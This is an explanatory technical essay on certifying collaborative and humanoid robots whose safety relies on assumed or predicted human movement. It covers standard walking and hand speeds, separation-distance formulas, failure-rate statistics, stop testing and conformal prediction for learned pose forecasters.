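# Validating safety guarantees that depend on predicting what nearby humans will do

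## What it means for a safety claim to rest on a model of human behaviour

Some machines are safe only if the people near them behave in a certain way. A factory robot may be safe only if workers walk no faster than a set speed, and an aircraft warning system may be safe only if pilots follow its instructions. Whoever certifies such a machine has to judge the assumption about people as well as the machine itself, and engineers have much better tools for judging the machine.

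A robot arm moves parts from a tray to a bench beside a walkway. As a worker comes along the walkway, cameras track her joints, and software forecasts where her body will be over the next few tenths of a second. The software predicts that she will walk past and stay out of the arm's way for as long as the arm would need to stop, so the arm keeps moving. Without the forecast, the designers would have to allow for her lunging sideways at any moment, and the arm would stop far more often. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, built an arm that works roughly like this. If the worker instead turns to catch a falling part, her safety depends on how far the forecast allowed for that movement, and on whether anything else halts the arm.

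Traditional industrial robots avoided the problem by working behind fences. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) point out in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that a manufacturer then had to show only that the fence kept people out, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe. This still assumes that nobody climbs over the fence, but that assumption is easy to check. Without a fence, the safety claim depends far more on assumptions about what people will do.

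A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This definition is close to the one in BSI's *safety case* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* adds that the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Both definitions tie the case to a particular operating environment. This matters when the environment contains people, because a case built on trained engineers in a laboratory does not carry over to temporary staff in a warehouse in December.

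A *human model* is any statement a safety argument relies on about what people will do. It can be a single limit on how fast people move or a trained neural network. A *predictor* is a human model that runs inside the machine and forecasts where a particular person will be over the next few moments.

A *safe state* is a condition the machine can reach at any time in which it does no harm. Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, describe a paper guillotine whose operator must hold down two buttons during a cut. If the operator releases either button or the power fails, the cut stops and springs lift the knife and the clamp back to their top position. For the robot arm, the safe state is standing still. The controller that Thumm and colleagues use pairs every small step of the intended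 movement with a braking manoeuvre that ends in a full stop, and it carries out the step only if the whole sequence passes a collision check. Otherwise the arm continues on the last sequence that passed, which also ends in a stop. Since the arm starts from rest, it always has a checked way of stopping, whereas an aircraft in flight has no safe state that is as easy to reach.

### The argument in three premises

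Safety cases that depend on people's behaviour share a skeleton, whether or not anyone writes it down:

1. The machine does no harm as long as people stay within the human model.
2. People stay within the model with a stated probability.
3. When people leave the model, the machine detects it in time, or no harm follows anyway.

In symbols, with "inside" and "outside" referring to the human model:

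P(harm) ≤ P(harm | inside) + P(outside) × P(harm | outside)

Premise 1 bounds the first term on the right, premise 2 bounds P(outside), and premise 3 bounds the last factor. Suppose the target is one harmful event in a million hours and the machinery itself contributes almost none of that risk. If workers act outside the model once in a thousand hours, the arm must cope with all but one in a thousand of those departures to meet the target.

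Premise 1 needs ordinary engineering evidence, such as measured stopping distances, reaction times, component failure rates and perhaps a mathematical proof. Safety cases developed around this kind of evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe classical safety cases as dependent on predictability, meaning that the same inputs produce the same outputs. Brakes are fairly predictable in this sense.

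A safety claim that rests on a model of human behaviour needs statistics about people, gathered while they do the actual job beside the actual machine. One successful trial shows very little. Wagner (2017) argues in *Implications of robot motion planning on testing and validation* that testers of probabilistic sensing and planning software have to confirm that the rate of missed detections is no higher than the safety argument assumed, which takes many more tests than checking whether a function works. The same reasoning applies to a claim about how often people do something unexpected.

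Designers can always make premise 2 easier to support by widening the model. A model that allows people to move in any direction as fast as a human body can is nearly certain to hold, but a robot arm that relies on it will stand still for much of the day. Commercial pressure therefore favours narrower models, which are harder to validate statistically.

Evidence for premise 3 has to come from the departures themselves. A machine may use *out-of-distribution detection*, which checks at run time for inputs unlike the model's training data, and it needs a response that works once it detects one. Testers can stage departures, but only ones they have thought of. Eder and colleagues noticed the same gap in the draft guidance for collaborative robots, which assumed that engineers could predict and counter every hazardous condition before the robot went into service. They argued for moving part of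 the assurance to run time, with monitors that check the robot's current behaviour against explicit safety requirements.

### Where the human model sits

A safety case can use the same assumption about human behaviour at different points, and an error in that assumption weakens the case differently at each one.

The model of human behaviour may be a fixed bound in the design. Hauke and colleagues specify that a guillotine cutter must respond within 250 milliseconds of the operator letting go of the buttons, a time matched to the distance between the buttons and the knife. This limit assumes a maximum hand speed. At 2 metres per second, the speed that Thumm and colleagues take from the standard ISO 13855 for any part of the body, a hand covers half a metre in that time. The machine computes nothing about the operator while it runs. An error in the bound affects every machine built to it, but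 anyone can check the bound by timing the hand movements of enough volunteers.

The model of human behaviour may be a predictor that runs in the machine as it operates. The safety claim is then about a particular worker over the next fraction of a second, and it changes many times a second. An error puts that worker at risk at that moment. Engineers check a predictor by comparing many of its forecasts with what people then did.

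The human model may also stand in for people during testing or comparison. One example is a simulated pedestrian who steps in front of a simulated car. Another is a *reference driver model*, which simulates a competent human driver so that assessors can judge whether a machine did as well as a person would have. A faulty stand-in causes harm indirectly, by giving a machine a favourable test result it did not deserve. Further testing with the same equipment will not expose the fault, because the fault is in the equipment itself.

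A single product can contain all of these. Thumm and colleagues built a robot arm that uses a learned predictor to forecast movement at fixed instants and the fixed speed of 2 metres per second between them. They estimated how often a bad forecast would end in contact by placing recorded human movements at random positions around a simulated robot.

### What a failure rate per hour means

Machinery engineers express the required reliability as the *probability of dangerous failure per hour* (PFH). Hauke and colleagues note that PFH is now defined as the average frequency of dangerous failures of a safety function, although the old abbreviation remains. ISO 13849-1 sorts control systems by PFH into five *performance levels*, from a (least demanding) to e (most demanding). Collaborative robots commonly have to reach level d, which covers rates from one dangerous failure in ten million hours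 to one in a million hours.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show the upper end of the range | The same for one machine running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years |

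The right-hand columns are calculated from p, the chance of failure in any hour. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the largest p consistent with a clean record is the value that makes this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Three million hours without a failure therefore support a claim no stronger than one failure in a million hours. If one failure occurs, the same claim requires about 4.7 million hours.

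In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

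A fleet of a thousand arms would log three million hours in about four months, but pooling their hours assumes that a thousand workplaces are interchangeable. The rule also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Strigini (2025), a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, concedes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list reply, that this second assumption is "normally wrong", but defends the calculation because a claim that lacks support even when everything stays constant certainly lacks support when things change. That seems right. The 3/n rule is much better at showing that a claim is premature than at proving that a machine is safe.

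Instead of waiting 342 years, engineers calculate the PFH of a control system from the failure rates of its parts and the way they are connected. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives formulas for systems with one channel and with two. This works because relays and valves come with failure data. Operating experience then only has to add to existing confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) builds on the conclusion that, for very demanding targets, relying on failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing, so it combines failure-free operation with limited prior knowledge. Strigini cautions that confidence after a clean record depends heavily on how much confidence one could justify beforehand.

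That prior confidence is hard to establish for a human model because no data sheet covers workers' behaviour. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), the predecessor of the German guide, lists human behaviour and technical failure as factors in whether a hazardous event occurs and calls both "difficult to estimate numerically". It refers designers to reliability data and to the accident history of comparable machines, but a machine with a new kind of predictor has no comparable machines.

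Testing premises 2 and 3 separately takes far less time than the 342 years needed otherwise. Suppose observers log 3,000 hours of work in which nobody leaves the human model, and testers then stage 3,000 departures, with the arm stopping in time on every one. The first result limits departures to one per thousand hours, and the second limits the arm's failures to one per thousand departures. Multiplying the two gives a limit of one failure per million hours, at a joint confidence of about 90%. Thumm and colleagues similarly multiply the rate of missed forecasts by the chance that a miss leads to contact. The calculation holds only if the staged departures resemble the real ones. A worker bent double behind a pallet moves oddly and is also half hidden from the cameras, so the arm may perform worst in the departures that matter most.

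Thumm and colleagues reach a bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside level d, and call it "necessary but not sufficient" for that level. The standard also requires a suitable control architecture and measures against software and systematic faults, and their system has a single channel with no backup. The bound also depends on how long people spend in the robot's path, which is 2.3 minutes of each hour in their simulated workplace. If workers spent ten times as long there and failures rose in proportion, the bound for the same software would be about 10⁻⁵ per hour, in level b.

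### When past behaviour stops being a guide

All of these statistics are records of what people did, used to predict what they will do. The predictions can fail under *distribution shift*, a difference between the behaviour used to build or test a model and the behaviour that occurs when the model is in use. On a factory floor, a new work schedule or bulkier gloves could cause such a difference.

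*Behavioural adaptation* is distribution shift that the machine causes, as people learn how it acts and change what they do. Lift passengers put an arm between closing doors because they have learned that the doors reopen. A designer who had studied people around doors that did not reopen would have seen few people do this. Adaptation is difficult for a certifier because it begins after the machine goes into service, and a machine that reliably stops for people may cause more of it.

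Both cases assume *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the new cases and test cases would not change their joint probability. Names drawn from a hat are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but a child's heights at successive birthdays are not, because they increase with age. Thumm and colleagues use conformal prediction to draw a region around each forecast. The method delivers its stated probability only under exchangeability, which they describe as "unlikely to hold in unseen situations", so they added out-of-distribution detection.

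Records from live operation have their own problems. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine logs that count a monitor's errors without recording their type, so four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four needless stops or four missed hazards. They found that even a deliberately cautious reading of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

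They also describe a difficulty that better logging cannot remove. When a monitor intervenes, it changes the future that an assessor would have used to check the intervention. If the arm stops and the worker is unharmed, nobody can observe whether she would have walked past. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened, including how she would have moved, which requires another model of human behaviour.

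## The fixed human speed in robot safety standards

Most robots that share floor space with people rely on two fixed human speeds, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. Designers assume that anyone nearby could head straight for the nearest moving part at that speed, and they don't forecast what the person will do. They use *speed and separation monitoring*, which keeps the robot far enough away, or slow enough, to stop before the person reaches it.

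Two international standards govern the fixed human speed used in robot safety. ISO 13855, last revised in 2024, gives the human speeds and the method for converting them into distances. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the cells they work in. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), that revision took nearly eight years and incorporated ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate specification covering people who work beside robots.

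### Certifying the job and not the arm

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 for companies that install robots, avoids the term "collaborative robot", which manufacturers use in advertising, because only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. An application includes the arm, the gripper, the workpiece, the program and the surrounding equipment. An arm may be harmless when it hands over boxes of tissues, but the same arm is not harmless when it carries hot metal bolts, and a buyer could not determine from a certificate for the bare arm which of these jobs is safe.

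The robot standard covers workplaces where the public has no access or only restricted access and the people present are working adults.

The 2025 revision also changed how reliable a robot's safety functions have to be. In SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* (2025), Markus Bechtel, an engineer at the sensor maker, explains that the old edition often required performance level d regardless of the robot or its job. The new edition sets a level for each safety function based on the risk assessment, so the emergency stop and the speed monitor on one robot can have different levels. Assessors rate how severe an injury would be, how exposed people are, how likely the hazardous event is and whether a person could avoid harm.

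Exposure and avoidability are assumptions about how people will behave. An integrator who expects workers to enter the cell rarely, and to avoid the robot if it endangers them, will arrive at a lower required level and can install less reliable electronics. These assumptions therefore affect how reliable the stop must be as well as how early it must begin. I expect their effect on reliability to get less scrutiny because it ends up as a letter in a table.

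### The separation distance, term by term

ISO/TS 15066 gave the formula for the distance that a moving robot must keep from a person, and ISO 10218 now devotes an annex to it:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves towards her at 1 m/s. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake steadily to a halt.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
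|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance: how far a body part can get past the sensing boundary before the sensor responds | |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | |
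| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.20 m for C, Z_d and Z_r together |
| S | Total | 1.09 m |

The braking distance is half the robot's starting speed times its braking time, because a steadily braking robot averages half its starting speed. The person keeps walking for the whole 0.4 seconds until the robot stops, and the distance she covers makes up almost 60% of the total.

If she runs at 3 m/s, S_h rises from 0.64 to 1.20 metres, so the robot would need 0.56 metres more. Without that extra distance, and if the sensor located her exactly, she meets the arm about 0.29 seconds after detection, while it is still moving at roughly 0.4 m/s. If sensor errors use up the whole 0.20 metres allowed for them, she meets the arm a little earlier, when it is moving at almost 0.6 m/s. If none of the 0.20 metres is needed, the calculation still holds for someone approaching at 2.1 m/s. The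 allowances for sensor error can therefore compensate for an assumed human speed that is too low, though nobody should count on them for that.

Checking the other terms is ordinary engineering. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, analysed and tested the equation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In their description, external observer systems built into the cell do the monitoring, so the reaction time has to include the delay of those systems as well as that of the robot's controller.

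The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has its own version for machines that move. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a German maker of safety equipment, gives the basic formula as S = K × T + D_DS + Z. K is the human speed, T is the total response time, D_DS is the reaching distance past the safeguard, and Z collects supplements such as measurement error. If the hazard itself can move and nobody knows which way the person will approach, designers add a term S_M:

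S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m² + (a/2)t_c²

Here v₀ is the machine's starting speed, d its deceleration, t_m its braking time, a its possible acceleration and t_c the response time of the control system. For the robot in the example, which does not accelerate, S_M is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 metres, which equals S_r + S_s. The addition matters for mobile machines, which carry the hazard towards people who may be standing still. ISO also added a calculation for when the direction of the person's approach is known.

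The 2025 robot standard cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which ISO had replaced three months before the robot standard came out. The citation is dated, so under ISO's rules it refers only to the 2010 edition. The robot standard also excludes mobility hazards when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so an engineer working with such a robot has to combine documents that were not written to be used together.

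### Where 1.6 and 2 metres per second come from

The two speeds are older than collaborative robots. EN 999, the 1998 European standard that ISO 13855 developed from, used them to position light curtains and similar devices around presses and other fixed machines. United States rules for mechanical power presses use a hand speed of 63 inches per second, or 1.6 m/s. Since one set of rules uses this figure as a walking speed and another uses it as a hand speed, it seems to be more a convention than a measured limit.

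ISO (2010) justified the values by calling them "time tested and proven in practical experience". It left out running, jumping and falling. The 2024 edition repeats the justification and still leaves out all three, but adds a note that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower than the stated values. It also limits the standard to protecting people aged 14 and over, and includes a new annex explaining the formulae and values.

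Engineers choose between the speeds by distance. Pilz explains that they first calculate the separation using the hand speed of 2 m/s. If the result exceeds 500 millimetres, they may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, but must still keep at least 500 millimetres. This is probably because a person standing half a metre away can reach the hazard with an arm, while someone further off has to walk. As a result, a machine that stops in 310 milliseconds needs the same 500 millimetres of separation as one that stops in 250 milliseconds, ignoring the supplements.

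"Time tested" is real but limited evidence. If these speeds had been badly wrong, decades of use around presses ought to have produced injuries that someone traced back to them. But the record supports the whole arrangement, including the supplements, the fixed layouts and the habits of trained operators, as well as the speeds. Few people walk into a light curtain at full pace along the shortest line to the blade. The record does not show how often people exceed 1.6 m/s, which premise 2 of the safety argument depends on.

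Measurements of walking suggest that the chance of a person exceeding the standards' fixed speed of 1.6 m/s would not be tiny. Bohannon (1997), in *Comfortable and Maximum Walking Speed of Adults Aged 20–79 Years*, timed 230 healthy volunteers. Average comfortable speeds were all below 1.6 m/s, ranging from 1.27 m/s for women in their seventies to 1.46 m/s for men in their forties. When he asked for their fastest walk, the averages ranged from 1.75 m/s for women in their seventies to 2.53 m/s for men in their twenties, so the average member of every group could exceed 1.6 m/s without running. How often workers do so depends on how often they are in a hurry, which laboratory walking tests don't measure.

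A hand starts and ends a reach at rest and moves fastest near the middle, at almost twice its average speed. Suppose a worker reaches 60 centimetres in 0.4 seconds. Her hand averages 1.5 m/s, well within the limit. But if a light curtain stands halfway along the reach, her hand crosses it near peak speed. Assuming a standard smooth speed curve, it averages about 2.4 m/s over the next tenth of a second. A study that reported only the average speed of whole reaches would not show this higher speed. The problem shrinks as the stopping time gets longer, because the hand slows down before the machine stops.

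The 1.6 m/s figure is best read as an agreed design value with a good record around fixed machinery. The evidence doesn't show that it is an upper bound on how fast workers approach robots. This doesn't make the standard reckless, and a plant where people hurry can choose a higher speed.

### When contact is allowed

The second defence, *power and force limiting*, allows contact between the robot and a person but keeps it mild. Designers limit the robot's speed and force, round its edges or add padding. *Guidelines for the development and use of safety testing procedures* (2022), a workshop agreement published through the European standards body CEN, traces the force and pressure thresholds in ISO/TS 15066 to biomechanical experiments on when contact begins to hurt people. ISO 10218 now contains limits of this kind for both quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a body part against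 something, and transient contact, in which the body can recoil.

A simple model connects permitted force to permitted speed. Treat the body as a spring of stiffness k, and let all the energy of the collision go into compressing it. Then ½μv² = F²/(2k), which gives

v = F / √(μk)

where v is the relative speed at contact, F the peak force and μ the combined effective mass, given by 1/μ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot. Take illustrative values for a blow to the chest: a permitted peak of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, 40 kilograms for the body and 20 for the robot. Then μ is 13.3 kilograms and v is about 0.49 m/s. That is half the speed of the arm in the separation example, and a hard, sharp tool would bring it down further because pressure has its own limit.

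Force limiting removes the need to know when a person will arrive, but it still relies on a model of human behavior. The relative speed includes the person's own movement. Someone walking into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s already exceeds 0.49 m/s, so the limits can only control what the robot adds. The designers must also decide which body parts the robot might strike. CEN bases the test on the contacts identified in the risk assessment, whether from intended use or foreseeable misuse. If the assessment lists only hands and forearms and a worker bends down to look under the gripper, the robot may hit her face at a speed chosen for contact with her hands and forearms.

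CEN also notes that energy may describe the risk of some injuries, such as fractures, better than force does, yet the energy thresholds are derived from the force thresholds. A limit based on pain is cautious for a healthy adult but gives less assurance for someone whose bones break easily.

In practice the two defences work well together. Bechtel describes cells where the robot runs fast until sensors detect someone approaching, then switches to reduced power. In the earlier example, reduced power would have lessened the arm's contribution to the impact, but the collision would still have been painful for the runner.

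### Testing an installed cell

A finished cell needs a physical test, because the stopping time depends on the payload, the arm's pose and the program. COVR's *Maintain safe distance*, a protocol from a European project on robot safety testing, describes such a test for an arm that picks and places parts. A fence surrounds the cell on every side but the front, where a laser scanner detects people. The protocol's typical case of foreseeable misuse is an operator who rushes in to pick up a part the gripper has dropped.

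An actuator triggers the scanner in place of an operator, and the tester runs a wire from a measuring device to the point on the robot nearest the entrance. The robot, warmed up for an hour and carrying its real tool and workpiece, runs its final program. The tester triggers stops at different points along the path, because the location of the worst stop can't be known beforehand, and should repeat each test ten times. The tester then uses the measured stopping time to calculate how far a person would have walked at 1.6 m/s.

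COVR's example results show how fine the margins can be. The entrance is 1.85 metres along the measured line.

| Run | Time to stop | Required separation after the stop | Robot's final position | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 s | 1.034 m | 0.81 m | 1.844 m | Pass |
| 2 | 0.53 s | 1.098 m | 0.80 m | 1.898 m | Fail |
| 10 | 0.51 s | 1.066 m | 0.82 m | 1.886 m | Fail |

Run 1 passes by 6 millimetres. It would have failed if the person's speed over the 0.49 seconds had been set at 1.613 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s. The protocol measures the machine to within millimetres but takes the person's speed from the standard, and that speed is far more uncertain.

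CEN offers a similar example for mobile robots. A robot drives towards a stationary cylinder that represents a standing person's leg or the torso of someone lying down. The tester measures the gap that remains once the robot stops, and repeats each case at least three times. A note suggests adding 1.6 m/s multiplied by the stopping time if the worker might be walking, so human movement is again calculated rather than tested. The printed pass criterion also appears to be the wrong way round. It accepts a result if the largest measured gap does not exceed the minimum permitted distance, so a robot that stopped too close would pass.

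These tests provide little evidence about rare failures, and CEN does not claim otherwise. Ten clean runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26% per run, and three clean runs with one as high as 63%. CEN intends the tests to check that the safety function, as configured on site, produces the right behaviour. The performance level has to come from the manufacturer's component calculations. This division is sensible for hardware, but neither the tests nor the calculations check the human speed.

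COVR also requires a new validation after any modification to the program, which matters for any robot whose software changes often. If the robot adjusts its speed, path and protective zone while running, COVR recommends testing across a grid of positions, directions, speeds and payloads, and perhaps automating the whole procedure. For a cell with one fixed zone, tests at the highest expected payload and speed are enough.

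### The price in lost production

Worst-case assumptions slow robots down. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* says the usual practice is to set one constant robot speed to suit the most restrictive collision possible at a workplace, which lengthens every work cycle. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* notes that most safety improvements have reduced efficiency, which makes companies less willing to adopt the technology.

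How much production a plant loses depends on its layout, but the separation formula shows where the loss comes from. Keep the same reaction time, brakes and allowances as in the worked example, and let the robot choose its speed according to how close the person is:

| Robot speed | Separation needed if she may walk in at 1.6 m/s | Separation needed if she is certain to stand still |
|---|---|---|
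| 1 m/s | 1.09 m | 0.45 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.69 m | 0.29 m |
| Nearly 0 | 0.36 m | 0.20 m |

When a worker spends the morning at a bench 70 centimetres from the arm, the arm is limited to about half speed the whole time, even if she never turns round. It could run at full speed beside her if the system could predict with certainty that she would stay put for the next 0.4 seconds.

COVR's protocol allows a measured human speed to replace the fixed 1.6 m/s if the system can monitor that speed safely. But a sensor measures only how fast a person is moving now, while the formula depends on how far the person will move before the robot stops. Someone standing still can start walking within a few tenths of a second. That distance therefore has to be forecast, which is why engineers want to replace the fixed speed with a learned predictor.

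Lost production can also become a safety problem. Bechtel lists, as one benefit of better protective systems, that they remove the incentive to tamper with safeguards that keep interrupting work. A very cautious assumption about human speed may therefore lead workers to disable a scanner.

### Robots that can fall when they stop

A bolted-down arm is safe once it stands still, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing and may fall on a nearby person if its motors lose power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the emergency button on an earlier Agility Robotics model triggers a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without toppling.

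Those earlier models worked behind barriers. In September 2026, Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) announced a successor meant to work without them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to recognise people nearby, and stops or sits down if it needs to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

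Kneeling lowers the robot and gives it a steadier base, so it is a reasonable candidate for a safe state, but a person can keep approaching while the robot kneels. If a robot needed 0.1 seconds to react and one second to settle on its knees, someone approaching at 1.6 m/s would cover 1.76 metres before it finished. A person who appears from behind a blind corner may already be closer than that. The robot's body also sweeps through space on the way down, and it may be carrying a load, which for Digit 5 can be about 50 pounds.

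Agility's customers have logged more than 65,000 hours with its robots, according to Claims Journal. Even with no dangerous failures, those hours would support a dangerous failure rate no lower than about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which falls in performance level a. The earlier models had to stay behind barriers, so their hours provide almost no evidence about how people behave around a robot that kneels.

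ISO 10218 does not fill the gap, because it leaves out the hazards of mobility. ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, is intended to fill it but was still a working draft in 2025. CEN lists "dynamic stability", the ability to avoid falling over and hurting someone, among the safety skills that a robot may need to demonstrate. But the test methods it cites come largely from standards for personal care robots and wheeled service robots, and cover conditions such as slopes, door sills and slippery floors.

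## A learned model of a worker's movement inside a robot's stop function

If a learned predictor replaces the fixed human speed, the safety case needs evidence that wrong forecasts almost never lead to contact. Thumm and colleagues tried to supply that evidence. In the first version of their paper, from April 2026, they measured only how often people stayed inside the forecast regions. A later revision adds the hourly bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is just inside the range for performance level d.

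### The shield beneath the predictor

A controller separate from the predictor proposes the arm's movements, and it may itself be learned. A layer of software called SARA shield lets the arm take each short step only if it could still brake to a full stop, along the same path, before touching the worker. To check this, the shield calculates in every control cycle all the places that the arm and each part of the worker's body could occupy between now and the end of that stop (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*).

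A body part's *reachable set* is all the places it could occupy. The calculation is short when the body part is assumed to stay within a fixed speed limit v. If the sensors locate a hand with an error of at most δ, then t seconds later the hand lies within a ball of radius δ + vt around the measured point. The shield encloses the balls around neighbouring joints in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, thick enough to contain the limb between them. Schepp, Thumm and colleagues report in *SaRA* that their software does this for a person in a few microseconds.

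If we ignore δ, a hand that can move at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 40 centimetres of its starting point after 0.2 seconds and within 80 centimetres after 0.4 seconds. The volume of the ball grows eightfold, from 0.27 to 2.1 cubic metres. The hand is very unlikely to enter most of that space, and a predictor that has learned how people move could exclude much of it.

The shield's guarantee is a proof by induction, starting from an arm at rest. The proof assumes that the sensors' error and delay stay within known limits, that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, and that the arm follows its planned path closely. Thumm and colleagues keep the proof but use cameras and a neural network to compute the regions meant to contain the worker's body parts. As long as every region contains its body part, the arm cannot hit the worker while moving. The safety case then depends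 on how often a region fails to contain its body part.

### Turning past errors into a region

The predictor uses the last 50 video frames, or two seconds at 25 frames a second, to forecast the positions of 13 joints in each of the next ten frames, up to 0.4 seconds ahead. For each position it gives a best guess and a *spread*, an estimate of how far off the guess might be. The best guess is off by an average of 22 millimetres at 80 milliseconds ahead and 69 millimetres at 400 milliseconds. Average error is a poor measure of safety because the dangerous forecasts are the rare ones that are far off.

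Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to build a region that has a stated chance of missing the true outcome. Thumm and colleagues use *split conformal prediction*, in which engineers train the predictor on one part of the data and measure its errors on another part, the calibration set. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives the general definition, but an example with nine forecasts is enough to show the idea.

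Suppose the forecast errors on nine calibration movements are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 20 centimetres, and the engineers want a region that misses at most 20% of the time. If the next movement is exchangeable with these nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds 11 centimetres only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 20% chance. A sphere with a radius of 11 centimetres around the forecast therefore misses 20% of the time.

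With n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate of ε, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. The argument holds even for a poor predictor, whose large errors produce large regions. But if k is larger than n, there are too few errors to set a finite radius. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the level Thumm and colleagues chose, needs at least 9,999 calibration errors.

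Using the same radius everywhere would waste space around a worker who is standing still and might be too small for one who is turning round. Thumm and colleagues therefore divide each error by the spread that the network predicted for it:

score = distance between forecast and true position ÷ predicted spread

They find the threshold q from the sorted scores, as in the example, and draw a sphere of radius q × predicted spread around each new forecast. If q is 4, the radius is 8 centimetres for a hand with a predicted spread of 2 centimetres, and 40 centimetres for a hand with a spread of 10 centimetres. The system has a separate threshold for each joint at each time step, 130 in all.

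The stated miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, but they have only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of the true rate across calibration sets. With 9,999 independent errors and a target of 1 in 10,000, about one set in five gives a true miss rate above 1.6 in 10,000. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same distribution to choose the size of the calibration set, so that the target holds with a stated confidence. By the 3/n rule, engineers who want to be 95% sure that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 could set the radius to the largest of about 30,000 independent errors.

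### When the input looks unfamiliar

Thumm and colleagues use two out-of-distribution checks, one for the camera image and one for the recent sequence of poses. Each check gives a high score when small changes to the network that its training data hardly rule out would alter its output a lot. They set the thresholds so that the checks reject roughly 10% of familiar inputs.

When the check rejects an input, the system fills the gap with the pose that its last accepted forecast gave for that moment. Stopping the arm would be the simplest response, but the predictor needs 50 valid poses in a row, so one bad frame would block it for two seconds. If the check rejected 5% of frames at random, 92.3% of time steps would have no forecast. The system accepts a new forecast only if the sequence of poses passes the second check and the last three poses came from real images. Until then it keeps using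 the old forecast, which runs out after 0.4 seconds.

This rule cut the share of unusable pose histories to 12.6%, from 16.6% when all 50 poses had to be real, and raised the average error by only a millimetre. But the system still had a valid new forecast in only about 75% of time steps. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal guarantee is not calibrated for reused forecasts, so strictly speaking it does not apply in much of the other 25%.

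The tests used tiger images as strange inputs for the image check and poses in shuffled order for the movement check. Given one familiar and one strange input, the image check ranked the strange one as stranger 99.8% of the time, and the movement check did so 98.6% of the time. Both kinds of strange input are easier to detect than a worker in a bulky coat. On the test recordings, the checks removed 2 of the 436 forecasts that failed. If they had rejected failed forecasts at the same 10% rate as familiar inputs, they would have removed about 44.

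A likely reason is that the checks examine the past two seconds, while a forecast fails because of what the worker does next. If a worker stands normally at her bench and then lunges for a falling part, the two seconds of input before the lunge are ordinary. Out-of-distribution detection can help with a dirty lens or an unfamiliar posture, but this result gives no reason to rely on it for sudden movements.

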